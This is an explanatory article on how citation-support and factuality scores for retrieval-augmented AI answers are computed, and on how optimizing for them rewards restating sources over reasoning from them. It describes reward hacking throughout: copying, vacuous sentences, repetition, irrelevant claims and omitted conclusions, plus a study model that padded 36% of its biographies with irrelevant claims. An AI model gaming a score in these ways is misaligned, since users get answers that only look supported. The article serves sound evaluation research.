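# How citation-support scores reward restating sources over reasoning from them

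## How citation support is scored and what parroting is

Many AI systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves passages from the web or a private collection and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model then writes an answer, often with numbered citations. A common way to grade these systems is to count how many of the statements in an answer the retrieved passages support. This support score began as a measure of made-up content, and developers now also use it to choose between answers and to train models. A sentence copied word for word from a source nearly always counts as supported, but a correct conclusion that appears in no source may not. Developers who optimize for the score may therefore get a system that restates its sources when the user wanted it to reason from them.

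### Why anyone checks answers against sources

An answer's fluency doesn't show whether the model took a statement from a source or invented it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The annotators found the answers fluent and informative, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

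Few readers check citations, though doing so could help them find the bad statements themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got replies with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random citations, drawn from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants inspected a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, just under 10%.

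The systems have changed a good deal since 2023. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that a rising share of replies on all four used web search. They judged the replies largely grounded in the search results. However, some claims rested on results that the reply did not cite, and claims with no grounding, probably drawn from the model's memory, were often wrong. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and of "deep research" agents, which search at length before writing a report, found less favourable results. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, and 97.5% of one agent's statements lacked support in its own sources. Because the systems are this uneven and readers seldom check citations themselves, someone has to check for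 them, which at scale requires a program.

### The scoring procedure

Suppose a resident asks, "Did the new filters at the water plant work?" and the system retrieves two documents. Source A reads: "The water plant replaced its filters in March." Source B reads: "Lead in water leaving the plant measured 13 parts per billion in February and 4 parts per billion in April."

Scoring starts by splitting the answer into claims. The simplest split is by sentence. Each claim then goes, with its sources, to a checker, which may be a person but is usually a model, and the checker decides whether the sources support the claim. The score is the average of these verdicts. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it for an answer y of n sentences as

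R(y) = (number of sentences s in y for which g(s, P) ≥ κ) / n

where P stands for the retrieved passages, g is the checker's estimate of the probability that the passages support the sentence, and κ is a cut-off, 0.5 in their experiments. Other papers call much the same quantity faithfulness, groundedness or attribution. There is no standard recipe either: Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 300 evaluation metrics across 134 papers.

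The formula ignores where the citations stand. A benchmark called ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced, takes them into account with two measures. Its checker φ is a natural language inference model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, that is, whether somebody who accepts the first must accept the second. It returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a sentence s with the set of cited passages C, joined into one text,

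citation recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0.

Averaging over all sentences gives the answer's citation recall, so an uncited sentence counts as a failure however true it may be. Citation precision looks for padding among the citations. A citation c is irrelevant when it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations manage without it:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

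A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's citation precision is the average of these scores over its citations.

For example, the sentence "The plant replaced its filters in March, and lead fell from 13 parts per billion in February to 4 in April" might cite Source A, Source B and the minutes of a budget meeting. The three texts together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. The minutes support no part of it, and the other two sources entail it without them, so the citation to the minutes is irrelevant. Removing either Source A or Source B would leave the sentence without full support, so both citations count and precision is 2/3.

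Human raters can apply a looser standard. Liu and colleagues asked their raters whether they would affirm a statement beginning "According to the cited webpages, ...", and let them mark a citation as partly supporting a statement, which the ALCE checker cannot do. In Gao and colleagues' test, the automatic judgments of recall still matched the human ones 85.1% of the time. That is close enough for most people to prefer a program that costs almost nothing per sentence.

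The ALCE experiments also show that copying can earn high citation scores. Gao and colleagues used the top retrieved passage as the whole answer and cited that same passage. This scored 99.4 on both citation measures, while ChatGPT's own answers scored 73.6 on recall. But the copied passage contained fewer of the expected short answers than ChatGPT's answers did (35.1% against 40.4%) and scored much lower on fluency (20.8 against 66.6). ALCE reports correctness and fluency beside the citation scores, so these weaknesses are visible. An evaluation that uses only ALCE's citation scores would miss them.

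### Support is not truth

A support score measures agreement with the chosen texts, so how closely it matches truth depends on how accurate and complete those texts are. If a clerk mistyped the April figure in Source B, the sentence "Lead measured 4 parts per billion in April" would be false but still pass. A true statement about the plant that neither document contains would fail.

FActScore, an influential measure by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a given knowledge source supports. Splitting sentences into facts is useful because ChatGPT sentences in their data averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. For biographies, the knowledge source was Wikipedia. Min and colleagues point out that a search-based system would get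 a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page. They also acknowledge that the measure covers only precision. Questions that a model declines are left out of the average, so a model can raise its score by refusing more or writing less.

VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, moves closer to truth in the world by checking each claim against up to ten Google results, and it tries to make silence expensive. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. If an answer has T such claims and S of them are supported, then

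precision = S / T, recall = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where K is a target number of facts, set to the median for that kind of question. With K at 20, an answer of two well-supported claims has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and scores only 0.18. An answer of twenty copied facts scores 1. The recall term therefore penalises saying little, and does nothing about copying.

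The measure is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also used it to compare training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found that it gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Filtering out those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

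VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the two cases because contradictions were so rare. When they had people compare 320 claims with the search results, the results supported 176, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135, sometimes because no result confirmed the connection between the parts of a claim. Merging the cases is a sensible simplification for catching fabrication, but it also means that VeriScore penalizes a conclusion nobody has written down yet as much as a falsehood.

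### Six sentences about the water plant

The resident's question has an answer, but neither document contains it. Here are six sentences a model might write.

| Kind | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Copy | "Lead in water leaving the plant measured 13 parts per billion in February and 4 parts per billion in April." |
| Vacuous sentence | "The water plant has new filters." |
| Hedge | "The filters may be one of several factors behind the change in lead levels." |
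| Valid calculation | "Lead levels fell by about 69% between February and April." |
| Causal conclusion | "The new filters are the likeliest cause of the fall in lead." |
| Invalid leap | "The water is now safe to drink." |

Pham and colleagues give workable definitions of the first two kinds. They mark every word in a sentence that belongs to a run of five or more consecutive words also found in the sources. A sentence is copied if at least half its words are marked, and authored otherwise, so even a close paraphrase counts as authored. A sentence is vacuous if it passes the support test when the question replaces the sources. The resident's question already presupposes new filters, so "The water plant has new filters" tells the resident nothing, even though Source A supports it. Their examples include "A song was released", in reply to a question about a song.

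A hedge is wording that weakens a claim until it is hard to reject. A careful writer uses words like "may" to report real uncertainty, but the sentence in the table is so weak that almost no finding about the plant could show it to be wrong. It would hold if the filters had caused the whole effect, and almost as well if they had caused none of it.

The 69% figure appears in neither document, but anyone who accepts the two readings in Source B has to accept it, because (13 − 4) / 13 is 0.69.

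The causal conclusion depends on the background knowledge that suitable filters remove lead, on the replacement falling between the two readings, and on the absence of any other reported change. Two readings are not many, and a third document might overturn the conclusion, such as a notice that the plant had switched to a different well that same month. But the sentence only calls this cause the "likeliest", which is fair on the evidence available. It is also the only one of the six sentences that properly answers the resident.

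Both the calculation and the causal conclusion are valid new inferences: no source states them, but the sources justify them once the writer has made the background knowledge explicit. The claim about safety is new as well, and the sources do not justify it. Lead is one contaminant among many, and the water can pick up more of it in the pipes beyond the plant. A strict entailment test rejects the causal conclusion and the safety claim alike, for the same stated reason, that the sources do not entail them. (Real checkers are less consistent than that.)

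Parroting means answering by restating sources when the question calls for a conclusion drawn from them. Whether an answer is parroting depends on the question as well as the wording. If the resident had asked for the April lead reading, the copied sentence would have been a good reply. But if the question is "Did the new filters work?", restating Source A and then Source B is parroting, even if the model rephrases both so thoroughly that the answer shares no five-word run with them. That answer has a support score of 100%. Adding the causal conclusion would answer the question but, under a strict checker, lower the score to 67%.

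### From measuring to optimising

This is only a measurement flaw as long as the score describes a finished system. It matters more when developers act on the score, which they can do in several ways.

Best-of-n selection samples n answers to the same question and shows the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and scored them by citation recall.

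Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by making outputs that earn a high reward more probable. A widely used form is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and computes for answer i the advantage

A(i) = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each answer's advantage is its support score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training then makes every token, or word fragment, of the answer more or less probable according to that single number. If four answers to the resident have support scores of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, their advantages are roughly +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. If the two perfect scorers only restate the documents and the third answer adds the causal conclusion, training makes the restatements more probable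 and the third answer less probable, including its accurate report of the readings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Here, the answer with the higher support score in each pair is marked as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other answer's.

Developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty reduces the reward more the further the model moves from its starting behaviour. This limits how much the model changes, whether the changes are good or bad.

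This encourages reward hacking, in which training raises the measured score in ways that don't serve the intended goal, or that harm it. Amatya and colleagues found a clear case when they trained a model using a method whose reward counted any supported claim as correct. The model included claims irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of its biographies. Pham and colleagues argue that models can similarly exploit rewards based on support by copying sources.

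That contention should be tested against cases where copying is useful. Someone looking up a dosage or the wording of a contract may want only the source's own words, and Pham and colleagues grant that the ordinary support reward already works for such uses. In harder cases, like the resident's, the question is whether raising the support score, by selection or by training, produces answers that restate sources rather than reason from them, and what developers could score instead.

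## Choosing the test of support: what checkers do with inferences

Anyone designing a support score has to choose among at least four meanings of "supported", which run from narrow to wide. Under the narrowest, the source states the claim in the same words or a close paraphrase, as Source B states that lead at the water plant measured 4 parts per billion in April. The second is entailment, where the claim follows from what the sources state, as the 69% fall in lead does. The third is entailment with common knowledge. For example, "The lower reading came after the filter change" follows only if the reader knows that March comes before April. Under the fourth, the sources make a claim probable without settling it, as with the claim that the new filters are the most likely cause of the fall.

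### "According to the source"

Much later work builds on a definition that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. For a sentence s, a time t and a set of source passages P, it runs roughly as follows:

s is attributable to P if a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading s as of time t.

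The meaning of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is said. A reply like "He was 25 years old" depends on its context, so it first has to become a sentence that stands alone, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

That sentence is also the paper's main example of a permitted inference. The source passage gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date but not his age, and Rashkin and colleagues hold that a hearer would be right to affirm the sentence. They allow some reasoning over several parts of a source, including arithmetic. They are less sure about a second example, where the passage lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is easy, but the hearer also has to know that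 these three films make up the trilogy, and such knowledge varies from person to person.

The definition therefore leaves a good deal of room for inference, but the instructions to annotators remove much of it. Annotators had to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys and accept an output only if they could clearly and directly infer every part of it from the source. A slightly altered detail or some missing context was enough to fail an output. Annotators could also set aside items whose source took expert knowledge to understand, which removes some of the cases where an expert would see a conclusion that a lay reader would miss.

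The wording of the test is awkward for conclusions in any case. "According to the documents, the new filters are the most likely cause" sounds wrong even to someone who finds the evidence convincing, because the writer drew that conclusion and the documents don't discuss causes. "According to" works for restating a source, and tolerably well for calculations.

### The six sentences under a strict and a lenient test

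Suppose the strict test requires the two plant documents together to entail the sentence without any outside premise. The lenient test requires that a reader with ordinary background knowledge find the sentence a fair conclusion from the documents.

| Sentence | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: the two lead readings | Pass | Pass |
| Vacuous sentence: the plant has new filters | Pass | Pass |
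| Hedge: the filters may be one of several factors | Unclear; a pass if "may" only means that the documents leave it open | Pass |
| Valid calculation: lead fell by about 69% | Pass, if the checker can do the division | Pass |
| Causal conclusion: the filters are the likeliest cause | Fail; neither document says that the filters remove lead | Pass |
| Invalid leap: the water is now safe to drink | Fail | Should fail, but a careless checker might pass it |

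The lenient test separates the causal conclusion from the safety claim, but only if the checker knows something about drinking water. A checker who vaguely thinks 4 parts per billion is very little could easily accept the safety claim. A developer who mainly fears invented content has good reason to prefer the strict rule.

Some evaluations write that rule into the checker's instructions. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, the citation-checking instruction reads: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." A checker that follows it can combine the two plant documents but cannot fully accept the causal conclusion, however reasonable, because neither document contains the premise about what the filters remove. The rule excludes this kind of inference by design, so even a perfectly accurate checker would not fully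 accept it.

Wu and colleagues limit the penalty for inference in two ways. Their checker can label a claim "partial" or "insufficient material" where a yes-or-no checker would have to fail it, and their benchmark assesses the quality of a report's reasoning separately. A developer who used only their checker's instruction to compute a plain support score would lose both safeguards.

### Three kinds of checker and their mistakes

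The oldest automatic checkers in use are entailment classifiers like the one in ALCE.

A newer kind of checker is a small model trained specifically to check claims against documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) has 770 million parameters and matches GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples with realistic factual errors. These were meant to teach the model to check each fact in a claim and to recognise when a claim combines information from several sentences, so the training included at least that kind of inference.

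The remaining option is to prompt a general language model with the sources, the claim and an instruction. The developer can then change what counts as "supported" just by rewriting the instruction. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) compared prompting with training smaller models, and GPT-4 did best, at around 85% accuracy on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. The paper warns against over-optimism because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4, so the same model wrote and graded the answers.

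*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) put all three approaches through a harder test. It pooled seven datasets with human labels, with half of the claims supported and half not. Checkers were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes, and random guessing scores about 50. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the pooled data reached only about 80. Scores also varied widely with the type of question. When GPT-4 reasoned before giving its verdict, it scored 82.2 on a dataset with short claims and short evidence, but 59.2 on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions about their own fields.

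On ExpertQA, the kinds of checker also erred in different directions. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters wrongly rejected 27.3% of all the claims and wrongly accepted 17.8%. Only half of the claims were supported, so it rejected more than half of the supported ones. GPT-4 without prior reasoning wrongly rejected 8.0% and wrongly accepted 32.8%. When it reasoned first, its error rates moved closer to the classifier's, at 13.9% and 26.3%. Entailment classifiers don't always err towards rejection. On another of the seven datasets, most of the same classifier's errors were wrong acceptances.

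To find out why checkers fail, Li and colleagues read 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5. They attributed 66% to poor handling of detail, a broad category that covers numbers, dates, events and logical connections. Among the wrong rejections in that category, 39% came from a failure to draw an inference or summarise the evidence, often where a person would have found it easy. Among the wrong acceptances, 41% came from an inference that the evidence did not justify. For example, the model read that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" and accepted the claim that this person had become a traitor. Smaller groups of errors involved arithmetic or missing common sense. So this checker was bad at inference in both directions, rather than biased against it.

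Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the human annotators had seen whole web pages while the model saw only extracts. In one example, the claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, and the extract said that by 2026 Ireland would not have been in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier. If "the finals" means the World Cup finals, the extract supports the claim, because 2026 minus 24 is 2002. The annotators had marked the claim as supported, but the model rejected it, and Li and colleagues wrote that the extract could not support it. If researchers who study attribution can miss a subtraction, some human labels probably contain the same mistake.

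Better instructions helped only slightly. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail, and in another version they also told it to infer and summarise where the evidence required it. Both changes mostly replaced one type of error with the other.

These models are well behind current ones, but a more recent comparison shows a similar problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

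| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small trained checker | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 25% | 97% |

They then ran all five on the same set of AI-written answers to scientific questions. The checkers rated from about 3% to about 18% of citations unsupported, and Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise to strict checkers rejecting good citations. In a citation-by-citation comparison of three of the checkers, 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged as unsupported were rated supported by another.

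These differences come largely from the cut-off each checker uses to count a claim as supported. When Goo and colleagues compared the underlying scores of AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI, each had about the same chance, 87% to 90%, of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. A developer could therefore lower a strict checker's cut-off to accept more supported claims, but the checker would also accept more unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B accepts 90% of the supported claims and 46% of the unsupported ones.

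Neither benchmark reports accuracy separately for claims that need arithmetic, draw on several sources or share few words with their source. The closest figures on word overlap come from a related task, finding the passage that supports a given answer. In Goo and colleagues' data, keyword search and a Gemma language model each found the right passage 88% of the time when it shared vocabulary with the answer. In the quarter of the data with the least overlap, keyword search found it 31% of the time and Gemma 53%. Low overlap therefore makes evidence harder to find, even for a model that can read for meaning. These figures don't show whether it also makes a checker reject the right passage once it has it.

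### Testing citations singly or jointly

A checker can compare a sentence with each of its citations separately or with all of them joined into one text. For example, the sentence "The plant replaced its filters in March, and lead fell by about 69% between February and April" might cite two documents that each support only half of it. Both citations fail if the checker tests them separately but pass if it tests them together. If the writer splits the sentence in two and gives each half its own citation, both citations pass even when tested separately. Separate testing therefore penalises a sentence for combining sources, which a conclusion drawn from several sources can hardly avoid.

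DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks, computes citation accuracy in this way. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how this affected DualGraph, a research agent that keeps a graph of what it has found and uses the gaps to plan further searches. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, adding the graph raised the number of effective citations per report from 66.06 to 79.65, but citation accuracy fell from 61.15% to 57.55%. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with GPT-4.1.

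Shi and colleagues suspected that the scoring rule had caused the gap between the two versions. They rechecked 20 randomly chosen cases, this time assessing all the citations for a claim together. Accuracy was 90.51% with the graph and 90.41% without it, so the gap almost disappeared.

The re-check supports their explanation but does not settle it. They give no single-citation score for the same 20 cases, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 30-point rise comes from the rule and how much from the sample. A sample that small could also miss a real difference of three or four points. Joint testing also penalizes padding less, because a useless citation beside a good one no longer counts against the claim.

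Some rise was bound to happen if the checker tests for entailment. If one document entails a claim, that document plus another also entails it, so adding citations can't turn a pass into a fail unless the longer text confuses the checker. But a further document, such as a notice about a change of well, can weaken a conclusion that is only probable. A lenient checker therefore needs access to all the retrieved sources, including any the writer chose not to cite.

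Developers can deal with padding by keeping both tests, as ALCE does with citation recall and precision. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same for answers about video and audio, testing whether the citations jointly support a fact and then whether each one contributes. Before testing, they remove sentences that express reasoning, such as a closing sentence that begins "Therefore, the statement", and keep only those that describe something observable in the recording.

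This stops a support score from penalising inference, but it also means that a conclusion doesn't affect the score whether it is good or bad, so something else has to assess it. The sorting is also imperfect. On 580 sentences with human labels, the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 84.2%.

### A human audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues examined how reliable VeriScore's verdicts are. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from the answers of six model variants, without seeing VeriScore's labels. They could use only the search results provided, up to ten, and had to mark a claim as supported when those results stated or clearly implied every part of it. If the results were inconclusive, the claim counted as unsupported, as it does in VeriScore.

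The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims. On those claims, VeriScore was right about 97% of the ones it accepted but only 65% of the ones it rejected. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore, if anything, understates the share of supported claims.

The 35% includes only wrongly rejected claims that the search results stated or clearly implied. If a claim was true but no result stated or implied it, the annotators had to label it unsupported, and VeriScore's rejection counted as correct. The 35% therefore excludes any conclusion that depends on outside knowledge, like the one about the filters. An audit that judged truth would probably find even more mistaken rejections.

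The audit also doesn't show whether errors affect inferences more than plain statements. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies, and the results don't separate claims that restate one search result from claims that combine several. Some of VeriScore's errors may involve facts that a search result stated outright. Excluding claims on which annotators disagreed may also have removed many inferences, since people tend to disagree about those.

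The imbalance also depends on the evidence. When the same model checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. If the model had a general bias against inference, it should have appeared there too. The audit establishes that VeriScore's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances when it works from web search.

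### Bad checking or bad sentences

Suppose that authored sentences pass a support test less often than copied ones. The checker may be rejecting good inferences, or the authored sentences may really be wrong more often. Pass rates alone cannot tell these apart, as a little arithmetic shows. For any group of sentences,

pass rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of sentences that the sources really support, a is the share of supported sentences that the checker accepts, and b is the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts.

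Suppose all the copied sentences are supported and the checker accepts 95% of them, but it accepts only 70% of authored sentences. The authored sentences could all be supported, with the checker wrongly rejecting 30% of them (q = 1, a = 0.70). Or only 72% of them could be supported, with the checker accepting 95% of those and 5% of the unsupported ones (q = 0.72, a = 0.95, b = 0.05). The developer needs a better checker in the first case, whereas in the second the lower score correctly reflects unsupported sentences and the model needs to write more carefully.

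There is some evidence for each. Goo and colleagues found very low values of a in strict checkers, and Li and colleagues traced some wrong rejections to missed inferences, but neither measured a separately for copied and authored sentences. On the other side, every step away from a source's wording can introduce an error, as with the party leader who became a traitor.

A correct conclusion can also fail because the citation points to the wrong place. In Wan and colleagues' tests on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about videos, Gemini-3-Pro answered 86% of the questions correctly, but human annotators gave its citations only 24.8 out of 100. A correct conclusion with a misplaced citation should count as a failure of support, even though the reasoning behind it may be sound.

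To separate the explanations, people would have to judge copied and authored sentences from the same answers, using the same sources and without seeing the checker's verdicts. They would also need a written rule about which background knowledge they may use. Under the strict AIS instructions, they would mark the causal conclusion about the filters as unsupported, and the checker that rejected it would look accurate.

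## Working out which sentences a support score pays for

To work out what a support score rewards, a developer only needs to know how often copied sentences pass and how often authored ones do. Whether authored sentences fail because of bad checking or bad writing matters to anyone repairing the checker, but the incentive to copy exists in both cases.

### The copying equation

Take an answer of n sentences, of which a share ρ are copied and the rest authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the authored ones. The checker then accepts ρn × s_c copied sentences and (1 − ρ)n × s_a authored ones. Adding these and dividing by n gives the support score:

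R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Pham and colleagues, who derived this equation, point out that replacing one authored sentence with a copied one raises the score by (s_c − s_a) / n, although no authored sentence has become more reliable. Copying therefore raises the score whenever copied sentences pass more often than authored ones.

To find out how often that is, they sampled eight answers per question from four models that had not yet been trained on a support score. They used four question sets and three checkers. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows s_c − s_a, the pass rate of copied sentences minus that of authored ones, in percentage points. On ASQA, for example, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 18.3% of the authored sentences and 5.8% of the copied ones, a gap of 12.5 points.

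| Question set | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 12.5 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| RAGTruth | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| ClapNQ | 3.7 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| ELI5 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 13.4 |

Across all four models, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 showed a gap in the same direction in all 16 combinations of model and question set, and AlignScore did in 15 (the table shows the exception, on RAGTruth). The gap was widest on ELI5, a set of forum questions that ask for explanations. Copying therefore had the largest scoring advantage on the questions it suits least, since a good answer to them has to be written rather than assembled from passages.

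Human labels show that much of the gap reflects real errors. RAGTruth includes model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Across 131,087 sentences from those answers, Pham and colleagues found errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the lowest copy share to 0.6% in the tenth with the highest. Even a perfect checker would therefore reward a model for copying.

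With the human rates, s_a is 0.878 for authored sentences and s_c is 0.981 for copied ones. If a model raises its share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.40 to 0.73, its score rises from about 0.919 to 0.953 without any sentence being written better. (In one model that Pham and colleagues trained, the share of copied words, rather than sentences, rose by about this much.) To get the same increase by writing better, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would have to cut the error rate of its authored sentences from 12.2% to about 6.5%. Better writing also raises the score less as copying grows. One extra point on s_a adds 1 − ρ points to the score, which is 0.6 of a point when ρ is 0.40 and 0.27 when it is 0.73.

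Support scores also reward close paraphrase. Pham and colleagues sorted about 22,000 authored, non-vacuous sentences into thirds by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 74.8% of the least similar third. Conclusions that no source states probably fall mostly in the least similar third, along with loose paraphrases and mistakes. Pham and colleagues didn't separate these, so s_a for valid inferences alone is unknown.

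### When an extra sentence pays

A support score is the fraction of an answer's sentences that pass, so adding a sentence raises the expected score only if that sentence's chance of passing is higher than the current score. If k of n sentences pass and the new one has a chance p of passing, the expected score becomes (k + p) / (n + 1), which is higher than k / n exactly when p > k / n.

An answer with 19 supported sentences out of 20 scores 0.95. If the model adds a useful inference with a 0.85 chance of passing, the expected score drops to 19.85 / 21, or 0.945. The same inference would raise the expected score of an answer in which 14 of 20 sentences pass from 0.70 to 0.707. An added sentence raises the expected score only if its chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score, so no addition can improve a perfect score.

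The copying equation puts an answer's score between s_a and s_c if the answer contains some copied sentences and these pass more often than authored ones. A typical authored sentence then falls below the bar, and a typical copied one clears it.

Stopping early is sometimes right. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models add more speculative details as their answers get longer, and so make more factual errors. A biography is better without a guessed birth date. But the score sets the same threshold for including a guessed birth date as for including the conclusion the reader asked for, because it has no term for how much a sentence matters.

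Citation recall is also an average over the answer's own sentences, so the same threshold applies. Despite its name, it doesn't reward an answer for covering more. Citation precision falls further than recall when a conclusion that combines sources fails the support check. Suppose ten sentences have one good citation each, so both measures are 1. Adding a conclusion that cites two documents and fails lowers recall to 10/11, or 0.91, and precision to 10/12, or 0.83, because both of its citations count as failures.

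A target number of claims changes the threshold much more. As long as an answer's S supported claims, out of T in all, fall short of the target K, VeriScore's formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

and one more claim raises the expected score when p > S / (T + K), which is half the current score. With K at 30, an answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.76, so the bar for the next claim is only 0.38. Adding the inference with the 0.85 chance raises the expected score to 0.778.

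This removes most of the incentive to leave out the inference, but it also rewards guessing. The score can't exceed 1, so until the answer has K supported claims, a new claim needs at most a one-half probability of being supported to raise the expected score. A claim with an even chance of support will therefore usually help. After that, recall is fixed at 1 and the required probability returns to roughly the answer's precision. Copying claims from the sources is still the safest way to reach K.

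K is also somewhat arbitrary because it is a median, so it depends on which models the evaluator compares. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K from different groups, and one model's score ranged from 0.442 with K at 5 to 0.331 with K at 29. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims instead, because K is a poor estimate of how many claims an ideal answer would contain. *Only Say What You Know* keeps the recall term and calls it helpfulness, although that term only counts supported claims.

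### Other cheap ways to raise the score

Copying and leaving things out are not the only options. The table shows how two common scoring rules treat several others.

| Added material | Share of supported sentences | F1@K in VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous sentence | Passes | Counts in full if extracted |
| Repeated claim | Each repeat passes | Each repeat counts and helps reach K |
| True but irrelevant claim | Passes if the sources contain it | Counts and helps reach K |
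| Hedged claim | Passes at least as easily as the plain claim | The same, unless dropped as unverifiable |
| Opinion or advice | Usually fails | Dropped, with no effect |
| Refusal as the whole answer | Depends on whether the checker accepts the refusal | Scores 0 |

Vacuous sentences are common even without a reward that favors them. Pham and colleagues found that 20% to 28% of the supported authored sentences in the untrained models' answers were vacuous, depending on the model. FActScore and VeriScore don't test for vacuous sentences.

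Repetition raises F1@K more than it raises a plain average. If an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 repeats one supported claim five more times, precision rises from 0.80 to 0.87, while F1@K with K at 20 rises from 0.53 to 0.74, because the repeats also count towards the target of 20. Amatya and colleagues show such a repeat in a biography, where VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims. *MedScore* (2025), a scorer for medical answers, notes that repetition can also lower a score, since repeating a false claim multiplies the error.

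An irrelevant answer can score very well. In one of Amatya and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the biography of a garden designer. The model replies that it may have no information about him and then explains what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward, and the relevance part could add at most 0.1. A relevance filter helps, but in their human audit, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, while only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A filter like that might also remove the background premise of an inference, such as the statement that the filters remove lead.

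Claims that are each supported can still form a false paragraph. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies for names that several people share. One biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth date with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Every claim had support in Wikipedia, so FActScore gave the paragraph 100%. When Chiang and Lee required all claims about one apparent person to match one real person, the scores of two of the models fell by 8% to 16%. A model that combines copied sentences could easily make the same mistake.

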